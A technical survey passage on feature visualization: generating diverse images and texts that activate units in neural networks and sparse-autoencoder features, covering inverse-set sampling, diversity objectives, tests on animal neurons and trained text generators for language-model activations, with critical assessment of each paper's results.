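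The starting image doesn't always decide the result. When Nguyen and colleagues started from a picture of a stuffed or cut-open pepper, the procedure produced a whole one. For one hidden unit, pictures of a white photocopier and a truck both turned into a yellow dog. The pepper unit may not respond to stuffing, or the procedure may drift towards whole peppers because they are much easier to reach. A facet's absence from the generated images is therefore weak evidence that the unit doesn't respond to it. Running a real photograph of a stuffed pepper through the network and measuring the unit's activation is a better test.

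The method also requires choosing the number of clusters, which Nguyen and colleagues did by hand. Because the clusters come from photographs, a facet missing from the dataset gets no starting image of its own.

### Rewarding difference directly

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found a simpler method. They generate several images at once by maximising an objective that includes a diversity term, which rises as the images become less alike.

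To compare images, they borrow a measure from research on imitating artistic styles. A layer of an image network consists of channels, each of which applies one pattern detector at every position. For each pair of channels i and j, they multiply the two activations at every position p and add up the products:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ aᵢ(p) · aⱼ(p).

The sum is large if the two patterns tend to appear strongly in the same places. The table of all these sums, called the Gram matrix, records which patterns occur together but not where in the image. Moving a patch of fur from left to right hardly changes the matrix, while replacing the fur with feathers changes it more.

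The program then computes the cosine similarity between the Gram matrices of every pair of images. The similarity is 1 if the entries of the two matrices are in the same proportions and 0 if they have no overlap. The diversity term is minus the sum of these similarities, so maximising it favours images with different textures over images with the same texture in different places.

One example is unit 143 in layer mixed4a of GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as Inception-V1. A single generated image shows two eyes and edges that all curve downwards, which suggests that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some of the images have no eyes and one has edges that curve upwards, but all of them show fur. The dataset examples broadly support the reading that the unit responds to fur, and they include a spoon whose colour and texture are close enough to dog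 fur to activate it.

The varied images helped here by ruling out a narrower hypothesis, just as the poodle and the terrier ruled out "spaniels" in the earlier example. The spoon has the texture without the dog, so it adds information that none of the dog pictures could.

Olah and colleagues also describe problems with the diversity term. It can add unrelated details, such as eyes, to make the images different, which is awkward for a unit like 143, where the question is whether eyes matter. It can also make the images differ in unnatural ways. For another unit, which responds to balls, it doesn't neatly produce one picture of a football, one of a golf ball and one of a tennis ball. Clusters of real images can separate these better, though they may reveal less about how the network behaves on different data. A diversity term can take many forms, and in 2017 there was little understanding of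 which works best. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues still lists as open questions how different two images should be and how to measure the difference.

### Sampling from a generative model

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, combine the network under study with a generator, a second network that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic picture. The program adjusts the code rather than the pixels. Each step adds three changes to it:

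- a move towards codes that produce realistic images;
- a move that raises the activation of the chosen unit;
- a small random change, which helps the program explore.

For the first move, the program generates an image from the current code, and an encoder network turns the image back into a code. If the original code was unrealistic, the encoder returns an altered version, and the program moves a little towards it. Because the process keeps moving instead of stopping at a maximum, a single run can produce many different images.

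An earlier version, without this learned correction or the random change, produced images with little variety. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it repeatedly generated a close-up of the plant against a green background, much like the nine photographs that activate the unit most. The new version's images were about as varied as a random selection of cardoon photographs. The learned correction seems to account for most of the improvement, because the best version used almost no random change.

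Nguyen and colleagues also applied the method to a hidden unit known as a face detector. The method produced human and dog faces, but also objects that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house and something like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch. An image like the green hair would be hard to find in any photo collection. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán later compared their method with this one.

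A generator of this quality makes it harder to tell whether a feature of the picture comes from the generator or from the network being explained. If the generator can only draw fur as part of a whole dog, a unit that responds to fur will look like a dog unit. A photograph of a dog can mislead in the same way, because it also shows the fur together with the rest of the dog.

### Finding what a unit ignores

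A varied set also shows which changes to an image leave a unit's activation almost the same. To find these changes, Cadena and colleagues generate a batch of images that maximises the sum of three quantities: the unit's activations, a score for how natural the images look, and λ times the smallest distance between any two images in the batch. They measure distance using the activations in the preceding layer. For each unit, they use the largest λ that keeps the average activation above 90% of its maximum.

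The method uses the smallest distance between any two images rather than the average distance, because a set full of copies can still have a high average, as when points are stacked in the corners of a square.

Cadena and colleagues applied the method to VGG-19, an image classifier. In one fairly early layer with 256 units, the diversity term increased the smallest distance between images by a factor of 2 to 100, while average activation fell by no more than 10%. Units in a network with the same design but random parameters tolerated much less variation, so this tolerance comes largely from training.

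One unit responded to a dark grid on a brighter background. Across its images, the position and angle of the lines and the colour of the background varied, while the spacing and darkness of the lines stayed the same. Another unit responded to a round shape in the lower half of the image. The shape's size and colours varied, but its position did not. A single image for either unit would have shown a grid or a circle without indicating which details mattered.

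ResNet-50 was trained on the same photographs as the grid unit's network and is about as accurate, but few units in its early layers tolerated shifts in position as the grid unit did. The 90% threshold came from visual inspection, and a lower one would make every unit look more tolerant, so it is better to compare units or networks at the same threshold than to rely on a single figure.

### Showing generated images to living neurons

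A generated image is certain to activate the artificial unit it was made for, because the program measures the unit's activation at every step. Experiments on animals are a harder test, because the program optimises the image for a model of the neuron, and the real neuron may respond differently.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, ran such a test on mice. On the first day, they showed awake mice 5,100 photographs and recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex. Overnight, they trained networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. With these networks, they generated the image predicted to excite a neuron most, and then 20 "varied exciting inputs", which had to differ from one another as much as possible while keeping at least 85% of the best image's predicted response. The next day,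 they showed the mice these images and recorded the same neurons.

Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, not far below the predicted 85%. To check whether the images worked simply because they resembled the best one, Ding and colleagues also showed two sets of control images, all closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, than any of the varied ones. Random alterations of the best image produced only 55% of the response to the varied images, and patches of real photographs produced 63%. The program had therefore found particular changes that the neurons tolerate, since other changes of the same size or smaller reduced the response more. Most of these neurons were chosen because the model predicted a lot of variety for them, but a random sample of reliably recorded neurons supported the findings.

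In many sets, one part of the image stayed fixed while the other part showed different pieces of a single texture, a pattern nobody had described before. Ding and colleagues turned this pattern into a rule and tested it on new images made with that rule. These produced 86% of the response to the original varied images. Images made by a simpler rule, with the texture shifting across the whole area, produced only 31%.

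The experiment also indicates how much a dataset search can miss. Ding and colleagues ran 41 million patches of photographs through their model, and only 0.006% reached 85% of the best image's response. Only 37% of the neurons had more than 20 such patches. Those patches were less varied than the generated images but looked much like them, which suggests the generated images weren't just exploiting quirks of the model.

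### Whether to trust the images

Optimising images for an artificial network requires no separate model that could be wrong, but a generated image may activate a unit for different reasons than a photograph does. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) argues this in three ways.

Someone with access to a network can make the images generated from it show anything. In one experiment, a small circuit was added to Inception-V1, containing a classifier that distinguishes photographs from generated images with 99.5% accuracy. The circuit passes on the activation of a feather unit for photographs and of a doughnut unit for generated images. Activation maximisation therefore produces images of doughnuts, although the circuit's output responds to feathers in photographs. Doing this to the whole last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In ResNet-50,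 a different method made all 512 units in a layer produce nearly the same image, with no loss of accuracy.

Few networks contain such traps, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary Inception-V1. They used the 2017 method to generate images for its output units, then compared the activations these images caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs of the corresponding class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The generated images scored close to 0 over the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

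Geirhos and colleagues' last argument is mathematical. Suppose that a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and that we know only the images with the highest and lowest activations. If we guess 0.5 for any other image, we will be wrong by at most 0.5. They proved that no method of predicting activation from the two images can guarantee a smaller error, even if we know that the unit belongs to a neural network. No method can even guarantee to predict correctly whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

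For example sets, the added circuits are mainly a concern when an auditor examines a network somebody else built, and Geirhos and colleagues say this scenario may rarely be plausible. The comparison of activations is more worrying because it concerns a normal network and a widely used method. But it covers only that method and only output units, and images from a generator might score better because they look more like photographs. Some difference in the earliest layers would also be harmless, since those layers respond to fine detail such as edges.

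The theorem assumes that we know only the two extremes. A varied set with activations at several levels contains more information, but it still can't guarantee anything about a unit that could behave in any way between the examples. The same is true of real photographs. This is a reason to test an interpretation on new inputs, however the examples were found.

Geirhos and colleagues advise using generated images to explore rather than to confirm, and always together with other methods such as dataset examples. They add that even this combination may fail, because other researchers have shown that dataset examples can be manipulated too. Unit 143 is a fair example of how to follow this advice, since the generated images suggested fur and the photographs were used to check this.

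The trick with the 512 identical images relies on the very high activations that activation maximisation usually reaches, because the added units are inactive at lower levels. The program might therefore be improved by keeping activations within the range seen in real images. This would make the trick much less effective, though the circuit that recognises generated images by their appearance could still mislead the program.

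## Sampling the inverse set of a neuron

Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán choose a range of activations in advance and generate many different images whose activations fall inside it. These images are a sample of what they call the neuron's inverse set, which contains every image that activates the neuron within that range. Activation maximisation instead looks for the single image that activates the neuron most.

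### The inverse set

For a neuron whose activation for an input x is f(x), the inverse set contains every x that satisfies two conditions:

z₁ ≤ f(x) ≤ z₂, and x is a valid input.

The researcher chooses the limits z₁ and z₂. A valid input has pixel values in the permitted range, such as 0 to 1, and looks like a natural image. *Inverting Neural Networks* (2026) presents methods that start from a random image and search for an input with a prescribed output, without requiring that input to look natural. The resulting images look random and are far from anything in the training data.

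A unit with only two inputs has an inverse set that is easy to draw. Take images of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and count all of them as valid. The unit's activation is

f(x) = σ(2x₁ + x₂ − 1),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Let z₁ be 0.8 and z₂ be 1. The logistic function reaches 0.8 at t = 1.386, so an image belongs to the inverse set if

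2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2.386.

All possible images form a square, and this condition cuts off a triangle with corners at (1, 0.386), (1, 1) and (0.693, 1), which covers about 9% of the square.

Activation maximisation would return only the corner (1, 1), two white pixels, where the activation is 0.88. It would return the same image for any unit with two positive weights, so the result couldn't distinguish this unit from one with the weights (1, 2). The triangle distinguishes them by showing how far each pixel can fall. The first can fall only to 0.693, while the second can fall to 0.386, because the first has twice the weight. The sloping side also shows that if the first pixel gets darker by 0.1, the second has to get brighter by 0.2 to keep the activation at 0.8.

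In a deep network, the set has a far more complicated shape. If the network is built from piecewise-linear functions, the set is made up of many flat-sided regions like the triangle, and *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) describes how to compute it exactly. But the number of regions can grow very quickly with the size of the network, and the exact set would still include images that look like noise.

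Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán therefore settle for a sample of a few hundred images that should represent the set. The simplest sample would be all the training photographs with activations in the range, but there may be none, because a photograph can contain something the neuron responds to and still produce an activation below z₁.

### Finding ten seeds

The sampled images must differ from one another while keeping the neuron's activation within the set range. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán therefore maximise the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of images, subject to the limits on activation. Solving this pixel by pixel produces noisy images, and distances between pixels are very sensitive to small changes. To address both problems, they add two networks.

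Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán took the generator G, which turns a code c into a realistic picture, from the Plug & Play method of Nguyen and colleagues, and they later compare their own method with it. The encoder E turns a picture into 4,096 numbers that describe its content. It consists of CaffeNet's layers up to the first fully connected one, which is two layers before the output. The problem becomes

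maximise Σᵢⱼ ‖E(G(cᵢ)) − E(G(cⱼ))‖², subject to z₁ ≤ f(G(cᵢ)) ≤ z₂ for every i.

The program adjusts the codes, but it measures distances after each code has passed through G and E. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán also tried comparing the codes directly, which is simpler, but the resulting volcano pictures had large white spots and barely looked natural. They suggest that the codes had moved apart by taking extreme values, and that measuring distances after E keeps the values within a range that G can handle.

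Solving this for 500 pictures at once would mean comparing 124,750 pairs and keeping every picture in the graphics card's memory. The program therefore begins with only ten, called seeds. It uses the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique that turns limits into penalties:

1. Start with ten random images and convert them into codes.
2. Give the codes a score that rises with the distances between the pictures and falls if a picture's activation is too low.
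3. Take 100 gradient steps that improve the score.
4. Increase the penalty for each picture that is still too low, and multiply the overall penalty weight by ten.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until all ten pictures are in the range.

This usually takes about four rounds, or four minutes on the graphics card used. The penalty applies to activations below the middle of the range, so that the seeds end up well inside the range and can then move in both directions.

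### Walking through the allowed region

The program produces the remaining pictures with single gradient steps. Each step moves the ten pictures away from one another and from the previous batch, while the penalty pushes them back if they leave the range. Without the penalty, they would leave the range after a few steps and never return. After each step, the program adds the pictures that pass the activation test to the sample and continues from the new positions.

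Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán compare this to a random walk. The 500 pictures form roughly ten trails, with neighbouring pictures only one step apart, so they contain less independent information than 500 pictures from separate searches would.

The walk takes very little computation. It needed about 85 steps to produce the 490 pictures after the seeds. It would have needed only 49 if every picture had passed the test, so about four in ten failed. To check whether the shortcuts harm the result, Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán generated 100 volcano pictures in three ways.

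| Procedure | Gradient steps |
|---|---|
| Optimise all 100 pictures together until the end | About 13,000 |
| Optimise ten seeds until the end, then walk | About 800, plus fewer than 35 |
| Stop the ten seeds once they are in the range, then walk | About 400, plus fewer than 35 |

The fast version saves more computation than the difference in step counts, because each of its steps processes ten pictures, while each step of the full optimisation processes 100. In total, it processes about 300 times fewer pictures. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán looked at the three sets and concluded that the fast method approximates the full one well, but they reported no numerical comparison.

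The user still has to choose the activation range, the number of seeds, the step length and how fast the penalty grows. These settings are hyperparameters, so the paper's description of the method as free of hyperparameters is an overstatement.

### What the samples contained

For CaffeNet's volcano unit, the program generated 500 pictures in each of six activation ranges, from 1–10 up to 50–60. The pictures included volcanoes, lava flowing through water, and ash clouds after an eruption. In their 2021 conference poster, Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán wrote that the unit's activation is proportional to the amount of lava and smoke. This claim goes further than the evidence, because they judged the amount by eye. Someone could test it by editing the lava out of a picture and measuring how far the activation falls.

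The toilet paper unit was a harder test of variety because the paper should always be white, so the pictures had to differ in something other than colour. The samples showed single rolls, rolls on holders, and packs with different labels and numbers of rolls. The Plug & Play pictures mostly showed a single roll, alone or on a holder.

Choosing an activation range was most useful for unit 197 of the layer conv5, a face detector in the middle of the network. Nguyen and colleagues had presented human and dog faces as one mixed set for what appears to be the same unit, which they number 196. When Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán sampled separate ranges, the human faces appeared mostly at lower activations and the furry dog faces at higher ones. They concluded that the unit responds more strongly to faces with fur. The pictures fit that explanation, but dogs also have longer snouts and different ears,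 so testing it would require pictures that differ only in fur.

The method can also sample the intersection of several inverse sets, which contains the images that activate each unit within its chosen range. The program adds a lower and an upper limit for each unit. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán did this for the monastery and toilet seat units, and for units in different layers. When they required an activation of 260–300 from the face detector and 20–50 from the toilet paper unit, the pictures had a face in the middle.

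Intersections might help to separate a unit's facets. For example, combining the face detector with a unit for a breed of dog should produce only the dog faces from the face detector's set. But an image in an intersection doesn't show that two units represent related concepts, since one picture can contain two unrelated objects. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the generator may be unable to draw the combination.

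Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán also sampled the gas station and phone booth units of a network similar to CaffeNet that was trained to recognise scenes, without having to train a new generator.

### The missing upper limit

The definition of the inverse set has two limits, but the working equations in the paper enforce only the lower one. The constraint that Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán give for the seeds is

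z₂ − f(G(c)) ≤ z₂ − z₁,

which simplifies to f(G(c)) ≥ z₁. They use the same inequality to decide when the seeds are finished and which later pictures to keep. The penalty doesn't supply an upper limit either, because it falls only on activations that are too low. According to these equations, a picture with an activation far above z₂ would pass.

In the two-pixel example, a range of 0.8 to 0.85 gives a narrow strip that excludes the corner (1, 1), where the activation is 0.88. The test as printed would still accept that corner.

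The program may include a check that the equations omit, since Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán say their pictures fall within the stated ranges. Stopping early should also limit the problem for the seeds, which usually approach the range from below. The visible difference between the human and dog faces suggests that the two samples didn't overlap much. But claims about different activation levels depend on the upper limit, so anyone using the method should discard pictures above z₂, which takes only one extra comparison per picture.

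The other half of the definition, that the images look natural, depends entirely on the generator G. The algorithm doesn't test whether a finished image looks natural, so in practice it samples only images that G can produce, which may leave out parts of the inverse set.

### Whether the method produces more variety

Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán compared the variety of their pictures with that of the Plug & Play method's pictures on three units. They measured variety as the mean distance between the encoded pictures.

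| Unit | Inverse-set sampling | Plug & Play method |
|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 5.58 | 4.82 |
| Cardoon | 6.00 | 4.99 |
| Toilet paper | 5.83 | 4.79 |

The new method scored 16% to 22% higher, but its program had the advantage of maximising distances measured with the same encoder. A fairer comparison would use an independent network. Mean distance can also reward duplicates, as in the earlier four-point example.

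The encoder is also part of the network under study, and the activation of a unit in the last layer depends on the picture only through the encoder's output. Maximising distance at a fixed activation therefore finds differences that the last two layers cancel out. These differences are worth knowing about, but they may not be the ones people notice.

The activation levels may also have differed between the methods. Plug & Play doesn't keep activations within a fixed range, and if its pictures had higher activations, there may have been fewer different pictures for it to generate.

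The objective itself also has a problem. For n pictures, the sum of squared distances between all pairs of encodings equals n times the sum of squared distances from the average encoding. Maximising it pushes every encoding away from the average, but doesn't stop two pictures from having the same encoding.

For example, if we place ten points in the two-pixel triangle to maximise the sum of squared distances between them, five go to the corner (1, 0.386) and five to (0.693, 1). The corner (1, 1) and the whole interior stay empty. Cadena and colleagues avoid this by maximising the smallest distance between any two points instead.

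Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán write that their objective is a way to get variety and coverage but "is not a strict necessity". They observe that the pictures are already far enough apart when they enter the range, and they stop the optimisation then. The good coverage may therefore come mainly from starting at ten random places and stopping before the pictures gather at the extremes.

In one experiment, all the codes started from the same random vector. The volcano pictures looked nearly the same without the distance term and were more varied with it, so the objective can add some variety. But the normal procedure starts from different vectors. Measuring the objective's contribution from those starts would require stopping the codes when they enter the range and comparing the results with and without the distance term.

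### Regions that the walk may miss

The idea of generating images for a chosen activation level predates the 2019 preprint. *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images in primary visual cortex* (2017) trained a network to predict the firing rates of 355 neurons, then altered noise images until the predicted rate reached a chosen target. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán presented an early version of their method at a symposium the same year.

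Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, examined level sets on a much larger scale. A level set contains all the images that produce one exact activation, so it is like an inverse set with a very narrow range. They used a more recent classifier, a version of ResNet-50, and sampled 60 units in each of six layers at 11 activation levels, which took 792,000 optimisation runs. Their objective penalises activations above and below the target.

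For each unit, Wang and Ponce first found an image with a very high activation. They then searched for images at the target activation level that were as different from this first image as possible, starting either from the first image or from random images. In every layer, the random starts led to more distant images on average. They were about 1.5 and 1.6 times as far away in two middle layers, and the ratio was larger in higher layers. Wang and Ponce conclude that level sets generally consist of separate pieces.

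If the inverse set is made of separate pieces, small steps from ten seeds may never reach a piece where no seed landed. Generating 5,000 pictures instead of 500 might not help, but using more seeds from different random starts might. The evidence for separate pieces is indirect, however, because it assumes that a search can explore everything connected to its starting point. A search that gets stuck would produce the same result.

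Wang and Ponce also measured how elongated the pieces are. Among images with the same activation around one peak, they divided the distance from the peak to the farthest image by the distance to the nearest. In the two-pixel triangle, this ratio is about 2.2, because the activation falls more slowly when only the second pixel gets darker. The ratio was large in the middle layers, so some kinds of change have little effect on those units. Just before the output, it averaged only 1.8, so different kinds of change reduced the activation at more similar rates.

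Wang and Ponce applied the same idea to neurons in monkeys. One neuron responded strongly to a reddish-pink round object. A loop of generated images at 80% of its maximum response showed the same shape in every hue, and real pictures of an orange, a green apple and brown toast also activated it strongly. This neuron is easy to describe as responding to round objects of any colour. But they usually found no simple label for how the images in a level set differed. This supports showing examples, but also suggests that extracting a nameable concept from them will sometimes fail.

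### Later work

Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán seem not to have gone beyond suggesting that concepts could be extracted from the inverse set. Hada's publication list includes a 2021 conference version of the inverse-set paper but no later paper on the subject. His 2022 thesis, *Approaches to Interpret Deep Neural Networks*, presents the inverse set alongside a second method, which finds the group of neurons responsible for a class. It reports that only a small subset of a network's thousands of neurons is associated with any one class. The 2020 paper did not test whether people understand a neuron better after seeing its inverse set, and its main network was an image classifier that was already old.

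In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid running a new optimisation for every picture. They train a network that arranges image codes around two centres, one for images that raise the activation of a unit or brain region and one for images that lower it. To generate a picture, they move the code of an existing image towards one of the centres and pass the result to an image generator.

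They compared this with an earlier method, BrainACTIV, on seven regions of the human brain, using a model to predict each region's response. When the aim was to lower the response, their pictures did so in all seven regions, while BrainACTIV's pictures raised it in four. When the aim was to raise the response, each method did better in three regions, and the two methods tied in the other. Their pictures were also more realistic than BrainACTIV's in all seven regions.

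The method is fast and can show what reduces a unit's activation, but it doesn't aim for a chosen range of activation. The variety in the images it produces comes from the starting images, and moving them all towards one centre may reduce it. A single centre also fits poorly with Wang and Ponce's finding that a unit can have several separate peaks.

*InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to language models. It studies a whole vector of activations instead of one unit, and trains a second model to generate inputs that produce nearly the same vector. In one experiment, a small model had learned to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. At one location in this model, inputs with different letters but the same count produced nearly the same vector, which showed that the vector contained the count but very little information about which letter was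 counted.

Huang and colleagues distinguish between the correctness and completeness of such samples. Samples are correct if every generated input belongs to the set, which the researchers check by running each input through the model. Samples are complete if they represent the whole set. If a kind of input is missing, the viewer may think the vector carries more specific information than it does. In one case study, the researchers could check completeness by listing the possible inputs.

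Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán made no such check, although they wrote that their toilet paper pictures show "how perfectly our sampling method covers the inverse set". Nobody can list all natural images, but a researcher could do a partial check by collecting real photographs that activate the neuron within the chosen range and looking for a close match to each among the generated pictures. Photographs without a match would show facets that the sampler missed.

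## Generating text that a unit prefers

The methods for generating images don't carry over directly to text. A program can follow the gradient by making a pixel slightly brighter, but text consists of tokens from a fixed list, and there is no token halfway between "dog" and "cat". A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, which a program can adjust smoothly, but the adjusted numbers usually match no real token. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, point out that replacing them with the nearest real token can leave only a low activation. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, had more success by treating each position as a weighted mixture of words. In a small model, their inputs activated neurons more strongly than the best text in a collection did, but other researchers failed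 to make the method work on BERT.

Later methods mostly search over real tokens. They start with an arbitrary text, use the gradient to shortlist replacements for single tokens, run some of the changed texts through the model, keep the best and repeat. Thompson and colleagues add a penalty for improbable text, because the search otherwise tends to produce gibberish.

This search can find inputs that are rare in any dataset. For a neuron that responds to phrases like "for example", it found the misspelling "exmaple". But it often gets stuck. In 60 runs on this neuron, each starting from different random text, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) improved the search by developing several groups of texts separately, and reached a higher activation than the standard method on 70% of 486 SAE features. Each feature still needs its own search,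 which took about 80 seconds in the paper's tests. *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature*, a forum post on an earlier version, reports five minutes per search and describes the approach as impractical for generating large amounts of text.

### Training a model to write the examples

De Schamphelaere and colleagues replaced these separate searches with a single trained generator. It takes a direction in another language model's activations and writes text that should produce activations pointing the same way. Huang and colleagues' InversionView and a similar method, InverseScope, also generate text to match a given activation. De Schamphelaere and colleagues' generator accepts any direction, including one the language model has never produced as an activation.

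The model under study, called the subject model, is Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight language model. At every token it passes a list of 5,120 numbers from layer to layer, known as the residual stream, and the study uses this list as it stands after layer 42. A direction v is also a list of 5,120 numbers. The score of a text x is

s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x)),

where hₜ(x) is the residual stream at token t. The cosine similarity reaches 1 when the two lists point the same way. Because the score uses the maximum, only one token in the text has to match well.

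The generator starts as a copy of the subject model. To give it a direction, the program rescales v and adds it to the generator's activation at a placeholder token in the prompt. Training then has two stages:

1. In supervised training, the generator learns to predict a real text from a direction, using 8 million pairs. Half of the directions are activations of the subject model, each paired with the passage that produced it. The other half come from SAE features, each paired with a passage that strongly activates the feature.
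2. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes eight texts for each direction, and the program runs them through the subject model to compute their scores. It then adjusts the generator so that texts with above-average scores become more likely. This stage has 300 rounds, with about 2,000 directions in each.

The first stage trains the generator to imitate text from a collection, and the second lets it improve on that text. Neither stage requires a person or a model to label what a direction means.

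The program scores a text without giving the subject model the direction, so anyone can check a generated text like any other example. This is an advantage over *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which trains one model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description. The score there depends on the second model, whose quirks the first might exploit. De Schamphelaere and colleagues' generator could still learn to write strange text that scores well. This seems not to have happened so far, since a separate language model assigned slightly higher probability to its texts than to the web passages whose activations they were meant to match.

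On 486 activations from text outside the training data, a single generated text had an average similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.57 for the best passage in a collection of 10 million tokens. On 64 of these activations, two versions of the token-by-token search reached only 0.39 and 0.40, and took 82 and 280 times as much computing time as generating 64 texts. This comparison somewhat disadvantages the searches, because they optimised a slightly different version of the score. Token-by-token search did better than another version of the generator in an earlier run on SAE features.

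### How often the texts activate a feature

A high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee that an SAE feature is active. The feature's activation at a token is

a = max(0, cos(v, h) · |v| · |h| + b),

where |v| and |h| are the lengths of the two lists and b is a fixed number for each feature. A higher cosine raises the activation if |h| stays the same, but the feature counts as active only above a threshold, which was about 1.6 here.

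De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested 512 features that they had not used in training, from an autoencoder with 131,000 features. They generated 64 texts for each feature and calculated how strongly the best text would activate it, on average, if they had generated only one or eight. The table compares these activations with the feature's highest activation in the 10-million-token collection.

| Texts generated | Best text activates the feature | Reaches half the collection's maximum | Beats the collection's maximum |
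|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 69% | 14% |
| 8 | 89% | 78% | 31% |
| 64 | 94% | 81% | 46% |

Most of the failures were among rare features. In the rarest quarter, the best of eight texts activated the feature 62% of the time, compared with 97% to 98% in the other three quarters. Success rates were much lower on a larger autoencoder with 2 million features, where the best of eight texts succeeded 46% of the time on average and 18% of the time in the rarest quarter. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that the larger autoencoder's features are narrower and so harder to activate, but they haven't tested this.

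A shortage of suitable text doesn't explain the failures. In a larger sample of about 2,000 features, those that the generator failed to activate were active a median of 2,760 times in 61 million tokens. Failure depended more on the type of feature. The generator failed on 38% of features that depend on a fixed template and 25% of those that depend on a position in a list or table, but on less than 5% of features for words and 2% of features for topics. A feature's direction may not contain enough information about the surrounding structure. Extra training on the failed features raised the overall failure rate from 12% to between 26% and 40%.

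### Recognising a concept from the texts

De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested whether the generated texts reveal what a direction represents by using directions whose meaning they already knew. They took 334 concepts from a published benchmark. For each concept, they computed the subject model's average activations on 48 texts that express it and on 48 that don't, and used the difference as the direction. Given only the generated texts, a language model judge then chose the concept from ten candidates.

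The judge chose the correct concept 93.7% of the time when given one generated text and 95.8% when given eight. With passages chosen from the 10-million-token collection for their similarity to the direction, it was correct 42.8% of the time when given one and 61.4% when given eight. With one real text written to express the concept, it was correct 95.8% of the time, so one generated text was almost as informative. When given texts generated for a different concept, the judge never chose the correct one, which suggests that the candidate list alone didn't reveal the answer.

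These figures leave out the benchmark's concepts about code and mathematics, on which the generator did much worse. With eight generated texts, the judge identified 70% of the code concepts and 42% of the mathematical ones. Over all 500 concepts, it identified 85%, compared with 49% for collected passages. Part of the difficulty is in the concepts themselves, since the judge identified only half of the mathematical ones even from eight real examples.

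Irrelevant content can mislead the judge. In one error, the concept was "structured lists" and all 64 generated texts were lists, but their items were about politics, and the judge chose a candidate that matched the topic instead of the format.

### Too little variety

The texts generated for a single feature tend to resemble each other. De Schamphelaere and colleagues measured this with the Vendi score, using two embeddings and eight texts for each of about 2,000 SAE features. The score runs from 1 if all eight texts are identical to 8 if they have nothing in common.

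They also measured coverage. For each feature, they took further passages that activate it, found each passage's similarity to the closest of the eight texts, and subtracted the similarity to texts for an unrelated feature. Facility location also uses similarity to the closest text to choose examples.

| Source of the eight texts | Vendi score | Vendi score, second embedding | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
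| Generated from the direction | 2.2 | 3.1 | 0.11 |
| Strongest in the collection | 2.9 | 4.5 | 0.14 |
| Written by a language model shown collected texts | 3.4 | 5.7 | 0.14 |

The sources rank in the same order with both embeddings, although the scores differ a lot. The last row covers only 159 features, but the generator scored 2.3 on those same features, so the choice of features doesn't explain the gap. A high Vendi score is useful only if the texts are relevant. The versions of the generator with extra training on rare features scored above 4 because their texts had little to do with the target feature.

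The lack of variety matters when a language model writes a description from the texts. De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave a describing model either the 16 strongest of a feature's 64 generated texts or 16 strongly activating passages from the collection. Half of a set of 40 unseen passages activated the feature, and a judge used each description to decide which ones.

Descriptions from generated texts led the judge to accept 38% of the activating passages, against 71% for descriptions from collected texts. They also led it to reject 99% of the other passages, against 91%. Detection accuracy is the average of the two rates, before rounding:

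(0.375 + 0.986) / 2 = 0.680 for generated texts, and

(0.708 + 0.912) / 2 = 0.810 for collected texts.

The descriptions from generated texts were therefore mostly too narrow. For example, one feature responds to verbs that report a scientific finding, such as "identified" and "revealed". The collected passages mentioned genes, a drug and earlier studies, and the description written from them covered discovery in general. It scored 0.88. The strongest generated texts were nearly all variations on a sentence about an analysis that had identified dozens of known compounds. Their description gave this sentence pattern as the concept and scored 0.62.

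Generated texts can also lead to a better description. For a feature that responds to "perpetuate", the collected passages were about harmful stereotypes and conflict, and the description included those negative contexts. The generated texts were about earthquakes and future generations, and the description based on them scored 0.88, compared with 0.72 for the one based on collected passages. De Schamphelaere and colleagues chose this feature as a best case. When features were divided into quarters by rarity, descriptions based on collected texts scored higher on average in every quarter.

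### Choosing the most varied texts

To remedy this, De Schamphelaere and colleagues used greedy farthest-point selection to choose 16 varied texts from the 64 instead of the 16 strongest. Detection accuracy rose from 0.680 to 0.694 when they measured distance by the words two texts share, and to 0.690 when they measured it by the subject model's activations. The better result closes only about a tenth of the gap to collected texts. The gain is also uncertain, because the describing model refused to process some of the generated texts, so the averages cover slightly different features.

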